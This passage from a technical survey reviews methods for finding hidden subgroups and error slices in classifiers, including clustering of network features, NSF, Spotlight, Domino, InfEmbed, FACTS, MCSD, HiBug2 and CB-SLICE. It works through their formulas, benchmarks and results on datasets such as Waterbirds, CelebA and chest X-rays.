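This also happened without an accuracy gap between the merged classes, so the features can reveal subgroups that we would not expect from the argument based on errors. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a two-layer network kept the shortcut feature after learning the true one, and separate parts of the network handled the two. Clustering therefore depends less than JTT does on stopping training at the right moment.

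However, airplanes and dogs are easy to tell apart. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on the 20 natural categories of CIFAR-100, similar subclasses stayed mixed. In the features, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs overlapped with lobsters, although bicycles and motorcycles were both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains.

Nguyen and Kornblith tested the same effect more systematically, using part of ImageNet with 13 broad categories of four subclasses each. Clusters matched the subclasses poorly when the categories were natural, but much better when the researchers assigned subclasses to categories at random. They suggest that a network learns separate features for each subclass when the members of a category have little in common, and can otherwise rely on shared features. This is discouraging for finding hidden groups, since most real classes are natural categories.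 A waterbird looks the same on land as on water, and an untreated collapsed lung may look much like a treated one apart from the drain.

The clusters also depend on the choice of network. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found the fine structure in two common image network families, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in an older one, VGG. Nguyen and Kornblith found that vision transformers, a newer design, gave worse clusters than ResNets. In VGG, the best clusters came from a layer before the penultimate one. Sohoni and colleagues found that a small convolutional network separated the digits clearly, but a fully connected one did not.

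Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear classifiers to predict the subclasses from each layer's features. The classifiers' accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, while cluster quality fluctuated. So features can contain the information needed to separate two groups without placing them in separate clusters, which is the gap in the argument above. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) adds some visual evidence that datasets differ in how clearly their groups cluster. In its two-dimensional plots of a network's features, the groups in Waterbirds look more clearly separated than those in CelebA.

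Clusters change between training runs. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same network several times with different random seeds, the clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well each time, but most layers grouped the images quite differently from run to run. Only the randomly assembled categories gave fairly consistent clusters, and only in the last few layers. A cluster that appears in one run could therefore be an accident of that run, so it seems sensible to check whether it reappears with another seed. Even a real group may sometimes fail this check, since the biopsy cluster appeared in 70% of GEORGE's runs.

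These studies show that features can retain hidden structure, but they used subclasses of roughly equal size, so they do not test whether clustering can find a group that makes up 1% of the data.

### Using the wrong centroid as the signal

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the centroid, or average feature vector, of each class instead of looking for separate clusters. It treats an example as a minority example if it lies closer to the centroid of another class than to that of its own. A waterbird on land counts as one if its features are closer to the average landbird's than to the average waterbird's.

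They justify this with a simplified model of the data. The label $y$ and the shortcut $a$ are each either 1 or −1, and they agree with probability $\rho$. The features are $x = (Ba,\; y,\; \text{noise})$, where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut relative to the true feature. The centroid of class $y$ is then $C_y = ((2\rho-1)By,\; y,\; 0)$, and the other centroid is its mirror image. An example is closer to its own centroid if the following quantity is positive:

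$$x \cdot C_y = 1 + (2\rho - 1)\,B^2\, a y$$

For majority examples, $ay = 1$ and the result is always positive. For minority examples, $ay = -1$, so the result is negative exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. If the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, as on Waterbirds, it only has to be about 5% stronger than the true feature. If it agrees only 60% of the time, it has to be more than twice as strong. The split is perfect under this condition, but the model assumes that the true feature and the shortcut have no noise.

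The selected examples are the errors of a nearest-centroid classifier, although the paper describes the method as exploiting how samples cluster. This is JTT's idea with a very simple model in place of one stopped early in training. The simple model is more practical because it cannot memorise rare examples and needs no stopping epoch.

The rest of the method, called NSF, removes the shortcut from the features. For each class, it averages each group's features and takes the midpoint of the two averages, so both groups count equally however rare one is. It then learns to rescale and shift each feature so that all members of a class move towards this midpoint, and trains a new final layer on equal numbers of majority and minority examples. All this takes seconds once the initial network is trained.

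| Dataset | Ordinary training | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |

The figures are the worst-group accuracies that Li and colleagues list. NSF averages 82.0%, level with group DRO, but only because it leads by almost ten points on CivilComments, which different papers may score differently. It trails group DRO on the other three datasets.

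On Waterbirds, the groups clearly contribute to the result. When Li and colleagues learned the transformation with random groups instead, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%. But they learned the transformation from the validation data, which has a larger share of minority images than the training data. NSF doesn't use these images' group annotations, yet it benefits from their number, much as GEORGE did in its best result. The theorem doesn't cover this situation either, because its condition fails at $\rho = 0.5$ however strong the shortcut is.

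On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, while average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. Worst-group accuracy was 60.4% for JTT and 74.5% for group DRO. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker shortcuts. When they reversed the CelebA task, so that gender was the label and hair colour the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, although ordinary training already reached 90.6%.

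## Searching image-text embeddings for error slices

An error set or a feature cluster is only a collection of examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. Slice discovery methods look for groups that a person can recognise, and some also propose a name for each group. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) formally defined the task in *Domino*, proposed a method for it and built a large test to compare that method with earlier ones.

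### The slice discovery task

A slice discovery method takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset, normally validation data held out from training, and returns a set of slicing functions. Each function takes an example and its label and indicates whether the example belongs to a particular slice.

A slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that it makes sense to a person. In their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues required accuracy on a slice to be at least 10 percentage points lower than on the rest of the data. No formula measures coherence directly, so they tested methods on slices defined by existing annotations, such as "wearing eyeglasses".

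If $S_u$ is a true slice and $\psi_v$ is one of the slicing functions that the method returns, the method succeeds when, for every $u$, there is some $v$ with

$$P(S_u = 1 \mid \psi_v = 1) > \beta$$

Each true slice needs a returned slice whose precision exceeds a threshold $\beta$. Recall is not part of the definition, so a function that picked out only five of the 56 waterbirds on land would pass. This is reasonable for diagnosis, because a few clear examples can be enough for a person to spot a pattern, but five images are not much use for retraining.

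### Spotlight

Domino builds on a simpler method. d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, searched the features of a trained network for a compact region with high loss. Each example gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre $\mu$ of the region:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\|x_i - \mu\|^2,\; 0\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the example's feature vector and $\tau$ sets how small the region is. The algorithm then moves and resizes the region to maximise the weighted average loss inside it:

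$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{with } \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the region could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. The researchers set $S$ to 2% of the data for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, they reduce the losses of the examples that the first one covered and run the search again.

Their best example comes from a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first region consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review that complained about a CD. Requiring the examples to lie close together therefore helped separate a real weakness from label noise, which the error-based methods above struggle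 to do.

Spotlight is less suited to finding errors caused by shortcuts. d'Eon and colleagues warn that a model trained on Waterbirds might represent mostly the background, so that no region of its features would contain an unusual mix of birds. If the features encoded only the background, a region of land images in the training set would contain 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. A model that relied on the background would have an error rate of 1.6% in that region and 15% in a region of water images. Spotlight would therefore choose the water images and miss the waterbirds on land, even though the model would get every one of them wrong.

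### How Domino finds and names slices

Domino avoids this problem by modelling the label and the prediction separately from the image. It works in three steps.

In the **embed** step, Domino converts each input into a vector with a cross-modal model, which places images and texts with similar meanings close together. For photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained two models on chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports about them. They trained another on 6,254 EEG recordings (measurements of electrical activity in the brain) and the neurologists' reports. This step does not use the classifier's own features, so Domino also works on a classifier that a developer can access only through an API.

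**Slice.** Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $\bar k$ slices. Each slice $S_j$ has a share of the data, a Gaussian cloud in the embedding space, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. Fitting the model means maximising

$$\ell(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{\bar k} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

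where $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its label, $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction, and $\phi$ stands for all the parameters of the slices. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to fit those estimates.

Many of these slices will contain mostly correct predictions. Domino therefore fits 25 slices and returns the few in which the labels and predictions differ most. A slice would rank near the top if 95% of its labels but only 20% of its predictions were "waterbird".

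The weight $\gamma$ balances the two requirements. At $\gamma = 0$, the model ignores labels and predictions and groups similar images. With a large $\gamma$, it groups images with the same type of mistake, even if they have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used $\gamma = 10$. They advise lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them. The published code for Domino has separate weights for the label and the prediction, both 1 by default.

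Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. Without the subtraction, the phrase would tend to describe the class.

A simplified space with two dimensions shows the effect. The first dimension measures how much an image looks like a waterbird, and the second is 1 for water and −1 for land. A slice of waterbirds on land has the average (2, −1). If 95% of waterbirds are on water, the class average is (2, 0.9). If the phrase "a duck" lies at (1, 0) and "a forest" at (0, −1), the slice average has a dot product of 2 with "a duck" and 1 with "a forest", so Domino would name the slice "a duck". Subtracting the class average from the slice average gives (0, −1.9), which has a dot product of 0 with "a duck"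 and 1.9 with "a forest", so the name becomes "a forest".

### A worked example of the slicing step

Suppose the embedding has a single dimension, with land at −1 and water at 1, and that two slices of equal size contain only waterbirds. Slice A is centred on −1, and the classifier calls 20% of its members waterbirds. Slice B is centred on 1, and the classifier calls 80% of its members waterbirds. Both clouds have a standard deviation of 1. The label is the same everywhere and drops out, so the odds that an example belongs to A and not B are

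$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{-2z} \times r^{\gamma}$$

with $r = 4$ if the classifier says "landbird" and $r = \tfrac14$ if it says "waterbird". The table gives the resulting probability of belonging to slice A.

| Waterbird's background | Prediction | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Landbird (wrong) | 0.88 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| Land | Waterbird | 0.88 | 0.65 | below 0.01 |
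| Water | Landbird (wrong) | 0.12 | 0.35 | above 0.99 |
| Water | Waterbird | 0.12 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |

Slice A consists of the birds on land when $\gamma = 0$ and the misclassified examples when $\gamma = 10$. When $\gamma = 1$, both properties affect membership, and the most typical member is a misclassified bird on land.

The next update depends on how often background and mistake coincide. If the first and last rows are each nine times as common as each of the middle two, the update at $\gamma = 1$ lowers slice A's share of "waterbird" predictions from 20% to 9%, so the slice becomes more distinct. If all four rows are equally common, the share rises to 34% and the centre moves from −1 to −0.62. The two slices then begin to merge, which is correct because the background is unrelated to the errors in this case.

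A weight of 10 is less extreme in practice than in this example, because Domino usually works with 128 dimensions and small differences add up across them. If the centres of two slices are half a standard deviation apart in every dimension, the embedding alone gives an image at the centre of one slice odds of about nine million to one of belonging to that slice rather than the other. The predictions in the example contribute odds of about one million to one at $\gamma = 10$.

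### The test on 1,235 settings

To be able to count the slices that a method misses, Eyuboglu and colleagues created models with known failures. Each setting in their test consists of a dataset, a classifier trained on it and at least one annotated slice on which that classifier does badly. They produced the failures in three ways:

- **Rare slices:** they removed most examples of a subclass, so that it made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
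- **Correlation slices:** they selected the data so that the label was correlated with another attribute, with a strength between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of the examples where the two disagree. These are the shortcut failures.
- **Noisy-label slices:** they gave 1% to 30% of the examples in a subclass the wrong label.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
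| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

A trained classifier may also fail on slices that nobody annotated, and a method that found one would get no credit. The researchers therefore added about 1,600 settings with simulated models, which make random predictions at chosen error rates. For photographs, a simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, and its errors outside the slice were scattered at random.

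Each method's score is its precision-at-10, the share of a returned slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. Each true slice is compared with the returned slice that matches it best. The hidden annotations determine that match, so a developer without them would have to look through all the returned slices to find the right one.

In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues selected 30,000 CelebA images in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model was right for 99.1% of people without a necktie, but they report only 51.9% for people with eyeglasses but no necktie. (The code they show for the second figure seems to count wrong answers, which would make the accuracy 48.1%, still about half.) Domino returned a slice of 69 images. The ten most typical images all showed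 people with eyeglasses and no necktie, and the phrases Domino suggested described them correctly.

Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It did worse on rare slices than on the other two types, and it had more trouble finding weak correlations than strong ones.

Precision-at-10 is also a lenient measure, because it counts only the ten top-ranked examples in a slice. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measured both precision-at-10 and the rest of the slice for Domino on ordinary networks.

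| Dataset | Precision-at-10 | Precision of the whole slice |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (label is sex) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.75 | 0.58 |

On Waterbirds, about half of the ten most typical images in the slice came from the right group, but only one in twenty of all its images did. In data with the training proportions, the two minority groups make up 2.5% each on average, so the whole slice contains the group at only about twice its usual rate. Konforti and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they chose the number of slices by silhouette score instead of using Domino's usual 25, which may have produced larger and more mixed slices. Even so, the results show that a slice can have a good precision-at-10 without being a usable list of the group's members.

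### What the embedding contributes

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the value of image-text embeddings by changing only the embedding and keeping the mixture model fixed. The table gives the mean precision-at-10 for simulated models, with 95% confidence intervals where they report them.

| Data | Image-text or signal-text embedding | Best embedding without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.570 (0.554–0.586) | about 0.48 |
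| Chest X-rays | 0.765 (0.747–0.784) | 0.695 (0.674–0.716) |
| EEG recordings | 0.697 (0.605–0.784) | 0.532 (0.459–0.608) |

For photographs and X-rays, the embedding without text is BiT, the general-purpose image network that also helped GEORGE on CelebA. Cross-modal embeddings clearly outperform it on both. For EEG recordings, their advantage is larger but less certain, because there were only 30 settings and the intervals overlap slightly.

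It is less clear that the text is responsible. The X-ray embedding was trained on chest X-rays and BiT on general photographs, so the difference in training images could explain the gap. On trained models, which are closer to real use, CLIP did no better than BiT on photographs. Stanford AI Lab reports an advantage of at least 9 percentage points for cross-modal embeddings, but that figure does not hold for these photograph results or for X-rays, where the gap was 7 points. Naming a slice requires text, but a strong image network trained without text may be enough to find one.

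The simulated models also show how much the labels and predictions contribute on their own. Domino's mixture model still reached a precision-at-10 of about 0.34 on photographs when it used features from an untrained network, which contain little about an image's content beyond simple colours and textures.

For trained models on photographs, CLIP and BiT embeddings both beat the classifier's own penultimate-layer features by nearly 15 points, but the gap between CLIP and the classifier's features was much smaller on correlation slices. On X-rays, the classifier's features performed worst on rare and noisy-label slices but were competitive with the cross-modal embeddings on correlation slices.

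This makes sense because a classifier that uses eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses. A classifier that has rarely seen vintage cars doesn't need to represent how they differ from other cars, so an outside embedding has more to add. Spotlight's difficulty with shortcuts is consistent with this. Features that encode only the background cannot separate waterbirds from landbirds, but Domino also uses the labels, which can.

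### Why a confusion matrix can beat the mixture model

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared ways of forming slices, this time giving every method the same cross-modal embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639 (95% interval 0.617–0.660). This was 105% higher than the score of the next-best method, GEORGE, which implies that GEORGE scored about 0.31.

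d’Eon and colleagues dispute the low scores for Spotlight, which they say do not match their own experience. They suspect a low learning rate. The comparison also ran each search for 1,000 steps, while d’Eon and colleagues used 5,000 in their own experiments, so Spotlight may be better than these results suggest.

On correlation slices in photographs, though, a trivial baseline beat Domino's mixture model. The baseline sorts the data into the cells of the confusion matrix, a table that counts every combination of true label and prediction. With two classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, there are four cells, one of which holds the waterbirds predicted to be landbirds. The baseline needs no embedding or clustering. It also did well on the correlation slices in the X-ray and EEG data.

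This result matters more here than Domino's lead on the other two slice types, because correlation slices make up 57% of the settings and are the only ones that involve shortcuts. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

If a classifier always predicts the label that the shortcut suggests, it is wrong exactly when the shortcut and the true label disagree, which is the definition of a correlation slice. The confusion matrix cell for waterbirds classified as landbirds then contains exactly the waterbirds on land. An embedding cannot improve on this grouping, but it can make it worse, for example by grouping birds by species or pose. Domino initially assigns each slice to one cell of the confusion matrix, then lets the embedding reshape the slices.

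In effect, the baseline is JTT's error set, split by class and taken from data the model has not trained on. It therefore has the same weakness when the classifier relies on the shortcut only partly. If the minority makes up a share $m$ of its class, and the classifier's error rates are $e_{\text{min}}$ on the minority and $e_{\text{maj}}$ on the rest of the class, the precision of the error cell is

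$$\frac{m\,e_{\text{min}}}{m\,e_{\text{min}} + (1-m)\,e_{\text{maj}}}$$

Liu and colleagues' ordinary model misclassified 27.4% of the waterbirds on land and 3.7% of those on water. In the next table, these error rates stay fixed and only how common the minority is changes.

| Share of waterbirds that are on land | Where this share would occur | Precision of the error cell |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waterbirds training data | 28% |
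| 10% | Correlation of 0.8, both attributes evenly split | 45% |
| 40% | Correlation of 0.2, both attributes evenly split | 83% |
| 50% | Waterbirds test data | 88% |

The confusion matrix works well when the minority is common. The strongest correlation in the test was 0.8, compared with 0.87 between bird and background in the Waterbirds training data, so some of the baseline's success may come from slices that were not very rare. On data as skewed as Waterbirds, most of the error cell would be waterbirds on water, as in JTT's error set, so an embedding that distinguishes land from water could still help.

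The baseline also always returns its error cells, even when the mistakes in them have nothing in common. A developer looking at a cell of missed collapsed lungs still has to notice that the drains are missing, and a single cell can mix the effects of several shortcuts. So for shortcut failures, Domino's main advantage over the baseline is that it can propose a name for a slice.

### How often the names are right

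Eyuboglu and colleagues measured naming only on photographs. A name counted as correct if it was the true slice's name or a listed synonym.

| Type of slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The 35% in the paper's abstract matches the lowest of the three figures, but their average, weighted by the number of settings, is about 39%. Ranking the right name first among thousands of phrases is impressive, and a developer can read ten suggestions in a few seconds. However, about 45% of the correlation slices had no correct name even in the top ten, and a developer can't tell from the list whether it includes the correct one.

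Domino can be useful without an exact match. In their introduction to the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues applied it to a standard ImageNet classifier used to detect cars. The classifier made 155 errors on 50,000 images, and some of those errors apparently came from mislabeled cars. Domino's slices included car interiors, racing cars, vintage trucks and police vehicles. These are plausible weaknesses, which a developer could check by collecting more such images. Another slice had no visible theme.

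Names can also be too vague to help. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino's descriptions could be very generic. Domino's top slice contained 64% of all the objects that the model had missed, and overlapped little with the five worst slices defined by known attributes. A slice that large is close to being a whole cell of the confusion matrix, so its name could hardly be specific.

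Konforti and colleagues used Domino to describe a slice of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, and one of its top suggestions was "man". They argue that such names can mislead because CLIP is separate from the classifier. A phrase from CLIP describes what the images have in common according to CLIP, which may not be what caused the classifier's mistakes.

### What the embedding and the phrase list leave out

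Domino can find a slice by its content only if the embedding represents the attribute that defines the slice. CLIP is still a common choice for photographs, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses it, but specialised data need a specialised embedding. Training one takes many inputs with matching texts, and Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that those texts mention the possible shortcuts. Radiologists often describe a patient's condition and the devices in the image in their reports, but they have little reason to mention a scanner's characteristic contrast. If a classifier used that contrast as a shortcut, an embedding trained on the reports might not capture it.

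The phrase list limits the names in a similar way. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues inserted each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". A slice that takes two words to describe, such as "car interior", can get only an approximate name from this list. For CelebA, they wrote roughly thirty templates and had a language model fill in the gaps, which allows longer phrases but requires someone to guess what kinds of description might matter. The X-ray list contained 159,830 texts from physicians' reports, so it covered only attributes physicians had written about.

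Missing features may be especially hard to name. Suppose most images of collapsed lungs in a dataset show a chest drain, and the classifier fails on those that don't. Subtracting the class average leaves a vector that points away from "chest drain", so that phrase would rank near the bottom of Domino's list. The top phrase would describe something else these images share, unless the list included a phrase such as "no chest drain" and the embedding handled the negation correctly. A developer who looked at both ends of the ranking would be more likely to notice the drain.

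## Later slice discovery: influence, amplified bias and named concepts

The images in one of Domino's slices have similar CLIP embeddings and similar predictions, but the classifier may still misclassify them for different reasons. Several later methods try to get closer to the cause of the errors, and some name possible causes before looking for slices.

### Grouping errors by the training data behind them

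Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that all errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason". They define the reason with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if one retrained the model without a particular training example. The influence of a training example $z'$ on a test example $z$ is

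$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Two misclassified waterbirds on land belong together if the same training images, perhaps landbirds in forests, pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

A full list of influences for one test example would be as long as the training set, so the method, InfEmbed, compresses each test example's gradient into a vector of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then clusters the test examples by running k-means on their vectors.

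A simplified case shows why this works. If only the last layer counts and $H$ is ignored, two examples are similar when the following product is large:

$$(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\;\times\; x\cdot x'$$

Here $y$ is the correct label written as a vector, $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $x$ is the penultimate-layer feature vector. If the model gives two waterbirds each a 10% chance of being waterbirds, the first factor is 1.62. If it instead gives one of them a 99% chance, the factor drops to 0.018. This separates errors from correct predictions, so InfEmbed doesn't need Domino's weight $\gamma$ to balance content against errors.

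On the 1,235 settings that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, InfEmbed beat Domino for every combination of data and slice type except noisy labels in EEG recordings. Its largest gain was on rare slices in photographs, where precision-at-10 rose from Domino's 0.40 to 0.65. On correlation slices, which involve shortcuts, precision-at-10 rose from 0.45 to 0.55 for photographs but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for medical images. The comparison leaves out the confusion matrix, which had beaten Domino's mixture model on correlation slices in photographs.

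InfEmbed also produces more false alarms than some other methods. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images with planted weaknesses, it found 91% of the weaknesses with a false discovery rate of 15%, compared with 85% and 7% for the best earlier method.

InfEmbed explains a slice by listing its opponents, the training examples that most increase the loss on it. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues added a signal (a tag, a stripe or a blur) to every training X-ray from one age group, but not to the test images. InfEmbed found a slice of failures from that age group, and about 80% of the slice's opponents carried the signal. But every training image from that age group carried it, so the opponents might have stood out because of their label rather than the signal. The researchers acknowledge that a person still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

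### Strengthening the shortcut before slicing

Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, deliberately make the network worse, as XRM does, but then use it to look for slices:

1. Train several networks with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, and keep each one at its highest training accuracy.
2. Choose the network whose probability for the correct label varies most within each class. A network that is confidently right on the majority and confidently wrong on the minority has a high variance.
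3. Within each class, fit a mixture of 36 slices to the images' CLIP embeddings and the biased network's raw outputs for all classes.
4. Rank the slices by accuracy, lowest first.

None of these steps needs group annotations. The second step addresses the tuning problem that hurt JTT, but it rewards any confident split of a class, whatever causes it.

FACTS only matched Domino on Waterbirds and CelebA, where both had a precision-at-10 of 1.0 and 0.9 respectively. It did much better than Domino on a harder test based on NICO++, a collection of photographs in different contexts. Yenamandra and colleagues used six classes, such as birds and plants, and tied each to one of six contexts, such as grass or water, so each class had five minority groups. When 95% of the images in a context came from its usual class, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27.

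The next table shows which information produced this result.

| Information used to form slices | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding and predicted label | 0.38 |
| CLIP embedding and an ordinary network's outputs | 0.36 |
| Biased network's outputs | 0.58 |
| CLIP embedding and biased network's outputs | 0.62 |

Most of the gain comes from the biased network, and CLIP adds only 0.04. NICO++ may suit this approach unusually well, because each context is tied to a different class. A biased network shown a bird on water will lean towards "waterways", the class tied to water, so its outputs reveal the context. With only two classes, the outputs couldn't distinguish five contexts this way.

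The slices are also far from complete. When the researchers cut each matched slice to the size of the true group, it contained 34% of that group on average, compared with 15% for Domino's slices.

### Making compactness part of the objective

Domino and InfEmbed rely on clustering to produce coherent slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* instead defines a measure of coherence and maximises it together with the loss. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP's, and calls a slice compact if its members have many links to each other. Each image $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm, MCSD, solves

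$$\max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \quad \text{with } \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss, $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ caps the slice's share of the data. The second term makes it costly to include an isolated image with a high loss, which is often just mislabelled. It can also pull in images that the model classified correctly. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an image with zero loss and eight links to the slice adds 4 to the objective, more than an isolated image with a loss of 3.

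On 886 of the settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, MCSD's precision-at-10 on correlation slices was 47.4%, compared with 36.2% for Domino. Wang and colleagues had measured 45% for Domino on correlation slices in photographs, so the two papers' figures don't show whether InfEmbed or MCSD is better.

The compactness measure needs no group annotations, so a developer could use it to compare methods on new data. It usually ranked the four methods in the same order as precision. The exception was correlation slices, where Spotlight's slices were more compact than Domino's but less precise. MCSD's high compactness is weak evidence that it finds better slices, since the algorithm maximises compactness.

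A test on the full CelebA dataset is more convincing. The model correctly identified 76.4% of blond people as blond, but only 33.8% of those in MCSD's slice, and all the images sampled from that slice showed men. Domino's slice had a similar accuracy (34.6%) but was less coherent, with men in more than half, but not all, of its sampled images.

### Adding reports and metadata

Medical images usually come with text that could help identify a slice. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to use radiologists' reports and scan metadata. They turned the metadata into short sentences, embedded the image, report and metadata with the same medical image-text model, and joined the three vectors. To name a slice, they looked for words that appear more often in the slice's texts than in those of correctly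 classified patients from the same class.

They planted three kinds of failure in chest X-ray classifiers. For the shortcut, they selected training data in which patients without a collapsed lung were more likely to have a supporting device, such as a tube. The table gives the mean precision-at-10 over 100 repetitions, with the failing group making up 20% of each test set. The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that have the relevant attribute.

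| Information used | Shortcut | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, without slicing | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

For the shortcut, adding reports to the images did not improve the score, and adding metadata raised it by 0.07. Metadata alone did best on the rare slice because that slice consisted of side-view X-rays and the metadata include the view. A developer with that field could simply compare accuracy by view. The advantage over the plain list of errors is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers scored the best of up to five slices but had only one list.

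The names were more useful. The most distinctive words for the shortcut consistently included terms such as "tube" and "line", so the texts helped identify the failure even when they did not help find its members.

In a preliminary run with noisy labels, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit clustered only the misclassified images of each class instead of the whole test set. For failing groups that made up 5% of the data, precision more than doubled with every type of embedding except metadata alone. It was a single run, but it suggests that restricting the search to errors can matter more than the choice of embedding.

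### Naming attributes before slicing

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) reverse Domino's order in *HiBug2*. They first describe every image in words and then look for combinations of words that match images on which the model has low accuracy, so each slice has a name from the start.

HiBug2 uses a multimodal GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. The model compares pairs of images to find differences and also suggests attributes that could make two classes hard to tell apart. Each attribute has a fixed list of tags, such as "standing" and "lying down" for pose, and HiBug2 gives every image one tag per attribute.

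With 20 attributes and four tags each, there are 80 possible slices with one tag, 3,040 with two and 72,960 with three. HiBug2 starts with single tags and discards any slice with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never make a slice larger, so HiBug2 can skip every combination that adds tags to a discarded slice. Chen and colleagues report that their search is 510 times faster than a naive one. HiBug2 then removes slices on which the model does better than on the broader slice they came from, since the extra tag doesn't explain the errors.

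Ten images is a low minimum for so many slices. If a model is 90% accurate and its errors are random, it will get at least four out of ten images wrong in about 1.3% of slices of that size. Among 10,000 such slices, about 130 would appear to have an accuracy of 60% or less. Chen and colleagues found about 500 error slices for CLIP, and a developer would need new images to tell which are real. HiBug2 can find a shortcut only if the GPT model proposes the relevant attribute and tags it correctly.

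### How CB-SLICE works

HiBug2's tags describe the images, but the classifier may not use the features they describe. Konforti and colleagues address this in CB-SLICE by analysing a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first predicts whether each concept on a fixed list is present, such as "black bill" or "forest", and then predicts the label from those predictions alone. If the label is wrong, the concept predictions show what inputs the final step received.

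**Select the concepts.** CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation examples and changes one predicted concept at a time. The score for concept $i$ is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

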